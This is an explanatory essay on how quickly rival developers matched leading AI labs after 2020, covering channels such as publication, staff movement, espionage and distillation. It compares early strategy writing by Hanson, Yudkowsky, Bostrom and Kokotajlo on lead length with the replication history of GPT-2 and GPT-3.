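# How Fast Rivals Caught Up with Leading AI Developers after 2020, and What Early Strategy Writing Expected

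## What a lead in AI is and how rivals can close it

A lead in AI is how much earlier one developer reaches a given level of capability than another, usually stated in months. OpenAI had a lead in May 2020, when it published its paper on GPT-3, a language model well ahead of anything other companies had shown. Other developers then built models as good or better, and the same has happened after several later advances. The leading companies now include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among those a little behind.

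Writers on AI strategy discussed leads before there was much to measure. Until about 2022, they debated how long a leading project could stay ahead and what would reduce its lead: published papers, departing staff, theft, or rivals having the same idea independently. Their arguments can now be compared with what has happened since 2020.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it by running it over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without training it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given date.

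Training a model takes compute, data, algorithmic insight and skilled staff. Training compute is the amount of calculation used, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities on how rivals matched GPT-3, sets a minimum of 10²³ FLOP for a "GPT-3-like" model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and, much more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025. Algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to design or train a model that lowers the cost of a given capability. People still disagree about how much it matters compared with compute. Those who hold the scaling hypothesis think most gains come from applying more compute and data to known methods.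 On that view, a rival who can buy enough chips already has most of what it needs to catch up.

These inputs differ greatly in cost. Rethink Priorities estimated that, for the average project to build a GPT-3-like model, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw training text. The first ratio is uncertain (the 90% interval is 3 to 81) and excludes anything a company must pay beyond salary to attract people who can do the work.

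All this produces the weights, the model's outputs and whatever results the developer publishes. These are all files, which can be copied at almost no cost. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute to produce that file, including failed runs and preliminary experiments, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Running a model of that size is also cheap. He estimated that BLOOM, a freely downloadable model similar to GPT-3, costs about $240 in compute to run for a day in which it writes 150 million words.

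Datasets and written insights are as easy to copy as model weights, but each chip has to be manufactured and supplied with power. Experienced engineers can't be duplicated either, but they can change employers.

### Months and points

A follower's distance from the leader can be measured in time or in score. The time gap is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current score. The score gap is the current difference between their scores, in points or per cent.

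Take an invented index on which the leader gains 15 points a year, with a follower 5 points below. The leader stood at the follower's level a third of a year ago (5 ÷ 15), so the follower trails by 4 months. Now double the speed of progress to 30 points a year and leave the 5 points alone. The leader passed the follower's level only a sixth of a year ago, and the time gap is 2 months. The general rule for steady progress is

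time gap = score gap ÷ the leader's rate of gain.

A follower that instead stays 4 months behind while progress doubles in speed will end up 10 points behind. So in the same year, the gap between two companies can grow when measured in points and shrink when measured in months.

Real developers also progress in jumps. If a follower releases nothing, its time gap grows by a month every month, even if the leader releases nothing either, while the score gap stays the same until the leader's next release. A single measurement of either gap therefore depends on the day it is made, so Epoch AI averages over many days. In a May 2026 analysis, it took the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for download) available on each day of the first five months of the year, and counted back to the last time the best model overall was not significantly better. The analysis used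 Epoch's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on that index.

The measured lag depends heavily on what "not significantly better" means. Epoch's researchers re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled test results, and they counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. This test favors the follower, and it gave an average lag of four months. A stricter test, which required the open model's best estimate to be higher, gave six. Published figures may differ by two months simply because of a choice like this.

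Some analysts report only a relative score. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, sets the best result of each period to 100 and rates every other model against it. This makes tests of different difficulty comparable, but it doesn't show how far behind a model is in time. A model that scores 90 might be two months behind the leader or twenty months behind.

All such measures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too small because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. It adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Publication dates also mislead, because developers sometimes delay papers. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind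 held back the paper on Gopher, a stronger model, for about nine months.

### Why the months matter

Strategists cared about leads mainly because caution takes time. A developer that is months ahead can pause to test or fix a system and still be first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that openness about code and science could tighten competition until no developer can win while using a safety method that slows it down or reduces performance at all. The invented index shows why the lead should be measured in months for this purpose. If a safety check takes three months, a leader 5 points ahead has time for it when progress runs at 15 points a year, because its lead is four months. At 30 points a year, the same 5 points give it only two months, which is too short for the check.

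Whether a lead of a few months is worth much else depends on how AI improves. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), contrasts two extreme cases for rival states. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the state that is behind loses little by waiting. If it improves abruptly at some threshold, getting there slightly earlier could bring a decisive advantage, so the state that is behind has a stronger motive to sabotage the leader's project before it reaches the threshold. This complicates the case for leads as a safety margin, because a leader would most want time for caution in the abrupt case, when its lead also looks most threatening to others.

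### The channels

A channel of lead erosion is a way for a follower to gain what the leader has. The leader's possible responses vary a good deal by channel.

Open publication and open-weight release need its consent. In open publication a developer makes papers, code or data public. In an open-weight release it offers the weights themselves, and from then on anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. (Rethink Priorities files both under open publication, which matters when reading its conclusions.)

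Once the leader has published, it cannot control what others build from the material. Rivals may attempt a replication, which means training a new model from scratch to match a known one in design and performance. Cottier's strict definition requires an identical architecture, random starting weights, and benchmark results within 2% of the original. Rivals may also do incremental research, in which they make a small change to known methods and get a comparable or better model without copying any particular one exactly. Both approaches can draw on published work from many developers, so rivals can still make progress, though more slowly, if the leader stops publishing.

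The demonstration effect is the help a follower gets just from learning that a method works and is worth its cost. A company can decide much more easily whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run after a rival has done so and shown the result. Keeping the technique secret does not prevent this unless the developer also hides the product.

Independent discovery, in which two developers reach the same idea without one learning it from the other, has a long history outside AI. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy cites a list of nearly 150 cases that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922, along with the near-simultaneous patent filings for the telephone. He notes that such lists show that duplication is possible but not how often it happens. Secrecy does not prevent independent discovery. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key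 cryptography and kept it secret, but others found the method independently and published it years later. Pruet and colleagues use the case to distinguish "technological secrets", which a clever enough person or machine can work out from scratch, from secrets about what people said and decided.

Companies can pay staff to stay, but those who leave for a rival take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which settings fail at large scale and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. A few experienced people may be enough for a rival to catch up. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that a developer with about $10 million for compute could match GPT-3 with around four people who had, between them, two years of full-time experience in training large language models.

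A leader's carelessness can be enough for rivals to catch up through leaked weights or espionage. A leak occurs when someone with legitimate access passes the weights on. In espionage, a rival or a state takes weights, code or research notes by breaking into computers or recruiting an insider. A determined intelligence service may succeed even against a company that has taken every ordinary precaution.

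Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the leader's model a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, through the interface that paying customers use, and saves the answers. It then adjusts its own model's weights until that model gives similar answers to the same prompts. The leader's weights never leave the leader's computers, but the follower gets worked examples that it would otherwise have to commission from experts or find by expensive trial and error. The follower still needs a model of its own to start from and the compute to train it.

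Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, by which companies turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The same post accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Anthropic's models without permission. A leading developer can forbid this in its terms of service and close suspicious accounts, but its control is partial because customers receive the model's answers and could train their own models on them.

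Followers seldom rely on one channel. Rethink Priorities describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of method spread first and make the full model easier to build. A follower may also need a new hire to make use of a published paper. The leader learns from its rivals' papers too, and may reach the next level of capability sooner as a result.

### Comparing expectations with the record

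Judging the early writers fairly requires considering what they expected from each channel, what has since been documented, and what would have stayed hidden even if it had happened. How much would have stayed hidden varies between channels more than one might expect.

| Channel | What outsiders can document | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Dated papers, code and datasets | How much a follower relied on them |
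| Open-weight release | The files themselves | Some of the later uses |
| Demonstration effect | Projects that begin soon after an announcement; participants' accounts | Whether the follower would have begun anyway |
| Incremental research | Papers that modify a known method | Work inside companies that do not publish |
| Replication | A declared copy with test scores | Failed attempts and undeclared copies |
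| Independent discovery | Two similar results close in date | An earlier secret discovery; a hint that passed between the teams |
| Staff movement | Job changes and founding teams | What people took with them in their heads |
| Leaked weights | A file in public circulation | A file that passed privately to one buyer |
| Espionage | Prosecutions and company disclosures | Thefts that the victim missed or kept quiet |
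| Distillation | Accusations by the company that holds the usage logs | How much of the follower's gain came from it |

The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against a public release than against a theft. If nobody can point to a public download of a model's weights, its developer almost certainly did not release them, but a lack of known thefts could mean that there were none or that several stayed secret. Cottier's 2022 study left out leaks by staff and espionage because they did not seem to have been relevant so far. That was sensible for a study of known cases, but it is weak evidence that theft had played no part.

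Distillation is hard to assess for a different reason, because the companies with the best evidence of it have a commercial interest in accusing rivals. Even complete access to a follower's files might not show how much the demonstration effect mattered, because that depends on what the follower's managers would have done if they had not known of the leader's success.

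## What strategy writers expected before 2022

Early writers on AI strategy disagreed mainly about how easily advances would pass from one project to another. Nearly all of them were writing about AI far more capable than anything that existed, so they argued from economics, older technologies and simple models. Many of their predictions were conditional, for example that a lead would be large if AI improved quickly or if developers stopped publishing, and a fair test has to take those conditions into account.

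### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* describes the main subject as the likelihood of a "hard takeoff", or "FOOM", a very rapid rise in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, and that this could happen within a single project. Hanson expected improvement to be spread over many projects.

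Hanson had long been skeptical of futures in which one part of the economy becomes self-sufficient. In *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), he counted a "local singularity" among them, along with space colonies and genie-like nanotechnology. He thought people would be slow to give up the worldwide division of labor because it made them rich. In *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, which he posted during the debate, he added that most people underestimate how much they depend on others, citing their willingness to restrict trade between nations.

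Hanson reasoned about AI projects in the same way. A capable system would need many specialized parts and a great deal of knowledge. A project that made everything itself could draw only on its own staff, while projects that traded or shared could use each other's work. He therefore expected the sharers to win and to stay fairly close together.

Yudkowsky expected much less trade in what AI systems had learned. He thought two systems with different designs would store their knowledge in different forms, and that translating between them could be a hard research problem. He also thought a self-improving AI might get so far ahead within days or weeks that rivals would have no time to copy anything.

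Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement comes partly from treating two kinds of sharing as one. A project can share its methods, which others can read about and apply to their own systems. It can also share what a system has learned, which a modern language model stores in its weights. Hanson could be right about methods and Yudkowsky about learned content.

Years later, readers were still arguing about whether AI systems could share what they had learned, in comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reassessment of the two men's predictions. One commenter pointed out that researchers had combined the knowledge of two neural networks just by averaging their weights. Another replied that this seemed to require networks with the same starting weights and early training, which would be a huge obstacle to sharing between large models trained separately by different groups.

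Hanson thought a runaway project was possible. When Yudkowsky (2008), in *Not Taking Over the World*, asked him what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson approved of someone planning for that case even if its chances were "rather small". He worried that people who overestimated those chances would neglect more likely futures. He and Yudkowsky therefore differed over how likely a runaway project was and how much emphasis to give it, but their debate gave no numbers for how long a lead would last.

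### *Superintelligence* and the length of a lead

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came closer to giving numbers. In its fifth chapter, Bostrom considers whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. His answer depends on how long a head start the leader has over its nearest rival and how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

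Bostrom estimated the head start from a table of technology races between states, mostly in nuclear weapons and rocketry. The United States tested a fission bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. In 1961 the two countries sent their first people into space within a month of each other. Bostrom concluded that a frontrunner is typically a few months to a few years ahead.

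He then compared that range with takeoffs of different speeds.

| Takeoff | How long it lasts | Bostrom's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | The first project almost certainly finishes before another starts |
| Moderate | Months or years | Could go either way |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Several projects probably go through it side by side |

A six-month lead could therefore be decisive or trivial, depending on how long the takeoff lasts. A rival six months behind would arrive after a two-day takeoff had ended, but would be present for nearly all of a thirty-year one.

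The historical table is rather weak evidence about AI companies. It covers states that knew what they were racing for and could spend almost without limit. The lag also depends on which follower one counts. China, for example, tested its first fission bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States. Language models also improve gradually, with no single dated threshold like a bomb test, so the length of a lead depends on the level chosen for comparison.

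Bostrom thought globalization and better surveillance might shorten the lag, because rivals would learn sooner which approach was working. But he expected some lag to remain, since a rival that had chosen a worse approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely. The same limit applies to rivals that learn from published papers. Concealment would help the leader, and Bostrom thought it might be easier than with nuclear weapons because a small team can do AI research with little conspicuous equipment.

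Some readers doubted that one project could pull away from the whole world. Bostrom calls the moment when an AI's own work starts to drive most of its improvement the crossover. *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the chapter (KatjaGrace, 2014), argues that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the AI.

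In the same discussion, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still produce only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a firm's assets than to let it start taking theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. If the change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

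Both sides' arguments allow for leads of a year or two in ordinary AI development. They disagreed about whether such a lead could ever give the leader control of the world, which depends on a takeoff that had not begun.

### What openness would change

In the 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom examined why leads form. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He described the leading companies of the time as highly open, though not as open as they could be. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and sometimes released the code. He also named the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread.

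He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. He therefore expected openness to let more groups run AI close to the state of the art, and to tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and power, because money buys computing power and governments can to some extent control it.

Closed development would make luck more important. Breakthroughs in algorithms would be more "lumpy, stochastic, and local", meaning they would come in large steps, at unpredictable times, and to one group at a time. Bostrom thought a single company or small group was more likely to get far ahead by finding a crucial algorithm than by acquiring most of the world's computing power. This suggests that rankings should follow spending on compute and data when methods are public, but that a smaller organization with a secret method might jump ahead and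 stay there until others found the same method.

Openness in AI research takes away a small lab's chance of a private breakthrough, but it also saves the lab from having to repeat other labs' discoveries. Suppose one lab has 100 researchers and another has 10. If each must make every necessary discovery itself, the larger lab should be more than ten times as likely to finish first, because success requires a series of discoveries. If the field shares its results and only one final insight is missing, the larger lab's advantage should be only about ten to one. Bostrom thought the balance between these effects would depend on whether hardware or software turned out to be the bottleneck, and he left that question open.

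He did not expect publication to erase a lead immediately. Copying a published idea takes time and effort, so its originator still has an effective monopoly for a while. Firms also have selfish reasons to publish. The best young researchers want to show what they can do, so a company that forbids publication finds it harder to hire them. A company may also give software away to increase demand for something else it sells, such as technical support. These incentives help explain why companies that were competing hard still published so much in the 2010s.

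Bostrom worried that a cautious team could lose its lead. In his example, a team has a fully functional AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it, so a rival less than six months behind could overtake it. The team might also lose by accepting a safe design that runs, say, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

More rivals make this worse, because only one of them has to go ahead without safeguards. If each rival within six months of the leader independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does rises from 10% with one such rival to about 65% with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Coordination also gets harder as the number of rivals grows.

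Even so, Bostrom noted that secrecy now would gain little if advanced AI is a long way off, because anything published today will probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A developer could publish early and stop later. But then its openness could not serve as a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the main reasons for being open. Bostrom also predicted that a company that is open when little is at stake may close once its results become valuable, and later behavior can test this prediction.

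### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, puts the worry about caution into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its s is the probability that no disaster follows. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

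Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, which makes winning worth just under s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it chooses full safety. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

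The paper finds that additional teams and better information about everyone's capabilities can also raise the danger. A leader that doesn't know how close its rivals are cannot cut safety in response to their progress. Transparency therefore doesn't always help in this model, though much of that result follows from the assumptions that the race has exactly one winner and that every added safety measure slows a team down. A real company can do well in second place, and may lose customers if its product is unsafe. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, enmity also raises the risk, but in some circumstances a close race is no more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

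### Kokotajlo on small leads in a fast world

The usual reply to Bostrom was that AI would improve gradually across many projects, so nobody would get far enough ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that premise but argued that one project could still get far enough ahead. He assumed a "soft takeoff", which, following Christiano, he took to mean a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

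He first argued from history, claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years before. In naval warfare, for example, a single ship of a new type could sometimes beat the combined fleets of the old type. He inferred that when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough to defeat the rest of the world.

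Critics disputed the historical examples. One replied that a German army sent from 1939 back to 1910 would soon run out of fuel, because the economy of 1910 could not supply it. The same critic pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had weapons roughly 30 years more advanced and still failed politically. Kokotajlo, who said he was not a historian, conceded that the fuel objection might be right.

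He then explained how one project could get so far ahead without being more inventive than everyone else combined. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish a discovery or hoard it, and every project can use whatever the others publish. If there are 1,000 public ideas, a leader with 100 private ones can use 1,100, and a second project with 60 private ones can use 1,060. Even if the rest of the world produced nearly all the public ideas, that doesn't put it ahead, because the leader can use them too.

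Kokotajlo saw three ways private ideas could get out: leaks, spies, and selling or using a technology in a way that makes it easy to copy. He expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common during a soft takeoff, since people and institutions would be much the same. If AI progress became ten times faster but leaks did not, a project could get much further between leaks. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought one company would be much less leaky than a whole economy such as Britain's, which had failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself.

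He thought rich backers could support a secretive leader for several years, so it would not need to sell anything revealing. DeepMind, he noted, was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He imagined the leading companies going quiet early in the transition, with the first about a year ahead of the second. Even if leaks and sales cut that lead to six months, he thought it might be enough. He equated six months with 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, although the speedup he started from gives only 5 to 50.

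Christiano objected that hoarding technology is expensive, because a project that sells its technology can use the income to buy computers and develop more. In a booming economy, backers who could afford to support a secretive project one year might be relatively poor the next. Kokotajlo thought this was a good point and suggested that a government could get around it by taxing the boom to fund a secret project. The two agreed more about states than about companies. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up.

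Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in early 2021 because of an error that he thought none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. The same number of hoarded ideas gives a shorter lead in time when the whole field speeds up. If everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

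He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

With the mistake corrected, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo said in the discussion that this brought him close to the opposite of his original conclusion, at least when many projects share in the progress. He still thought the original conclusion would probably hold if one company were doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began.

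The corrected argument is much easier to compare with events. If a leader relies on public research, its lead, measured in months, should shrink as the field speeds up, even without leaks or theft. A leader that produces a large share of the field's progress in secret could avoid this.

### What the atomic spies suggested

Bostrom and Kokotajlo both drew on the atomic bomb, but a 2021 essay on nuclear espionage and AI governance examined the espionage more closely than either. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, and Soviet agents passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of the spies independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which gave Soviet leaders some confidence that the design was genuine. The first Soviet bomb copied it.

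The theft was especially useful because it got around a shortage. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the ore left to the Soviet Union was poorly suited to the simpler uranium bomb but adequate for making plutonium. The stolen design therefore weakened a policy of controlling materials. The essay suggests the same could happen with AI, where limits on computer chips and limits on information might depend on each other.

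Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway estimated two to three years, though this seems to be an informed guess. Michael Gordin noted that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that it is unclear whether they saved any time, though he accepted that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty. Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb within a few years without spies.

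Publication also helped the Soviet Union, which makes the effect of the theft harder to isolate. Less than a week after bombing Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Soviet engineers used the report as a guide and a checklist, and filled some of the gaps with material from spies. Stalin chose to follow the American path closely because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. He already knew that it worked, so this is a nearly pure example of the demonstration effect.

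For AI, the essay concludes that spying will matter most if progress depends on a few key insights that are easy to write down. If the scaling hypothesis is true, spying would matter less, because the follower's main problem would be obtaining enough computing power and there may be no equivalent of the plutonium design to steal. Engineering details and knowledge about data could still be valuable.

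The essay also considers unwritten knowledge. An experienced researcher can often tell which ideas are worth pursuing, but no one can learn to do that from a stolen document. If leading projects owe their position to such judgment, spies will find it difficult to help others catch up, and hiring might be more effective.

The scaling argument is weaker when applied to modern AI because it rests on the idea that the thing worth stealing is knowledge of how to build a system. A state that steals the weights of a finished language model needs neither that knowledge nor the compute to train the model. For that kind of theft, the scaling hypothesis implies the opposite, because the more a model costs to train, the more a thief saves by copying it.

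### What these writers hardly discussed

Weights get little attention in this literature. Bostrom's 2017 list of things a developer might be open about included source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but not trained weights. Readers of Kokotajlo's post who considered theft imagined a rival getting the leader's source code and then struggling to learn how to use it. Overlooking weights was natural when a trained system usually did one narrow task and a rival could often train its own. In 2019, OpenAI gave writers a reason to consider them when it released GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in stages and made the release of weights a public issue.

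Because of that omission, these writers also said little about companies giving strong models away. Bostrom's economic reasoning gave grounds to predict it. A firm that makes its money from something else may gain by giving software away, and a free model can attract users and researchers just as free code does. But he applied this reasoning to code and ideas, and a rival that has those must still pay to train a model.

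Early strategy writing also barely mentions distillation through a public product. Kokotajlo came close when he listed selling a technology in a way that makes it easy to copy. In the discussion of his post, Wei Dai suggested that a company could avoid this by selling only the use of its AI, much as Google sells access to its search engine without revealing how it works. Kokotajlo liked the point that a company could profit without giving away its secrets. Both assumed that customers would learn little from using the product, an assumption that distillation undermines. Distillation also gets around part of Yudkowsky's objection to sharing learned content, since developers can train two models with incompatible weights on the same text.

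Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean had described distillation in 2015, but strategists had no example of a general-purpose model that anyone could query millions of times for a modest fee.

### The claims that events can test

Several of the expectations are definite enough to compare with what happened after 2020.

1. **Sharing keeps developers close together (Hanson, 2008).** Several projects should stay near the front, and those that trade or publish should keep up with those that don't. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one project pulled away using advances that others could not absorb.
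2. **The nearest follower is a few months to a few years behind (Bostrom, 2014).** Gaps of a few weeks, or of five years or more, would count against this.
3. **Public methods leave compute and data as the main differences (Bostrom, 2017).** Rankings should follow resources while developers publish. Once they stop, smaller groups should sometimes make large private advances.
4. **A close race discourages caution (Bostrom, and his model with Armstrong and Shulman).** Developers with rivals close behind should avoid long pauses and costly safety measures.
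5. **A project that goes quiet can keep its ideas for years (Kokotajlo, 2019).** Leaks and spying should not increase in step with the pace of AI progress.
6. **Faster general progress shortens leads in time (Kokotajlo's correction).** A leader that depends mostly on public ideas should see its lead fall in months as the field speeds up, even if nobody steals anything.
7. **Theft of ideas matters less when scale drives progress (the 2021 essay on nuclear espionage).** Followers with enough compute should catch up without stolen secrets, while those short of compute should gain little from stolen ideas alone.

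## How GPT-2 and GPT-3 were matched, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent stories and articles. OpenAI feared that people would use it to flood the internet with fake text, so it published only a small version and planned to release larger ones in stages while it watched for misuse. It also published a paper on how the model worked, so anyone who wanted the full version knew roughly what to build.

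### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, traces GPT-2's release through interviews with people at OpenAI and people who built similar models. The first of these models came in late May 2019, when a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a family of models that wrote fabricated news, along with other models for detecting it. The work had taken less than two months. The team also held back its largest news-writing model, but it put the training code online and sent the model to researchers who asked for it by email. The lead author vetted these researchers by looking up their names on Google.

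In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had never worked with this type of model before. The project took him about 200 hours and used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI staff explained their worries about misuse to him but didn't change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of superintelligent AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that AI developers needed to make a habit of taking their time before a release. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

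In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported that the two had no previous experience in language modeling. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not released its training data, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the students built their own from links with more than three upvotes. They filtered out duplicates and pages that were not in English. They also asked the GPT-2 team for advice but got no reply.

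Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the test datasets. Shevlane puts it slightly below the largest version of GPT-2 and above the second largest.

A single training run took about $50,000 of computing at cloud prices. The students trained ten models, using about $500,000 of computing that Google provided for free, and the first model was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month and skip the experiments could have done it for under $10,000.

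Google had a commercial reason to be generous, because code for training a large model has to suit a particular type of chip, and researchers who started on Google's chips were likely to stay with them. NVIDIA, whose chips competed with Google's, responded in August with Megatron, an even larger model of the same kind, and released the training code but not the weights. Bostrom had pointed out that a firm may give software away to sell something else. Here OpenAI's suppliers and rivals were doing so, and OpenAI had no say in it.

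Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had contributed to the decision to release it.

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. A malicious user would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Several companies also followed OpenAI's example, including Hugging Face, which held back its larger model although it publicly favored open release, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which did the same although it thought the danger was overstated. Companies can tell their researchers to delay publication, but universities have much less control over what their researchers publish, and they produce more than half of the papers at major AI conferences. Shevlane also thinks the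 field advanced in such small steps that most of the techniques needed for a copy were already published.

The students' dataset stayed in use longer than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that it became the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face's website, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. Training has since become far cheaper. Willison (2024) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained the smallest GPT-2, about a twelfth the size of the largest, in 90 minutes for $20.

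### Two clocks for GPT-3

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it through an online interface but did not release the weights. Shevlane found that GPT-3 was harder to replicate than GPT-2, and spare computing time from Google was no longer enough for a pair of students to replicate it.

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed account of how others caught up. It covers nine models in depth, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, meaning that they learned by predicting the next piece of text, used all of their weights in each prediction, and were trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier acknowledges that training compute is a flawed proxy for ability because developers can waste it, so he also compared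 the models' abilities.

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022, working from public sources and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Many of his figures are best guesses with wide intervals, and he warns that his database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

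He measured two delays from the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. No explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 succeeded until 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B and offered the weights to researchers who applied.

Other developers announced GPT-3-like models in between.

| Made public | Model | Developer | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
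| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | None |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | None |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | None |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | None |
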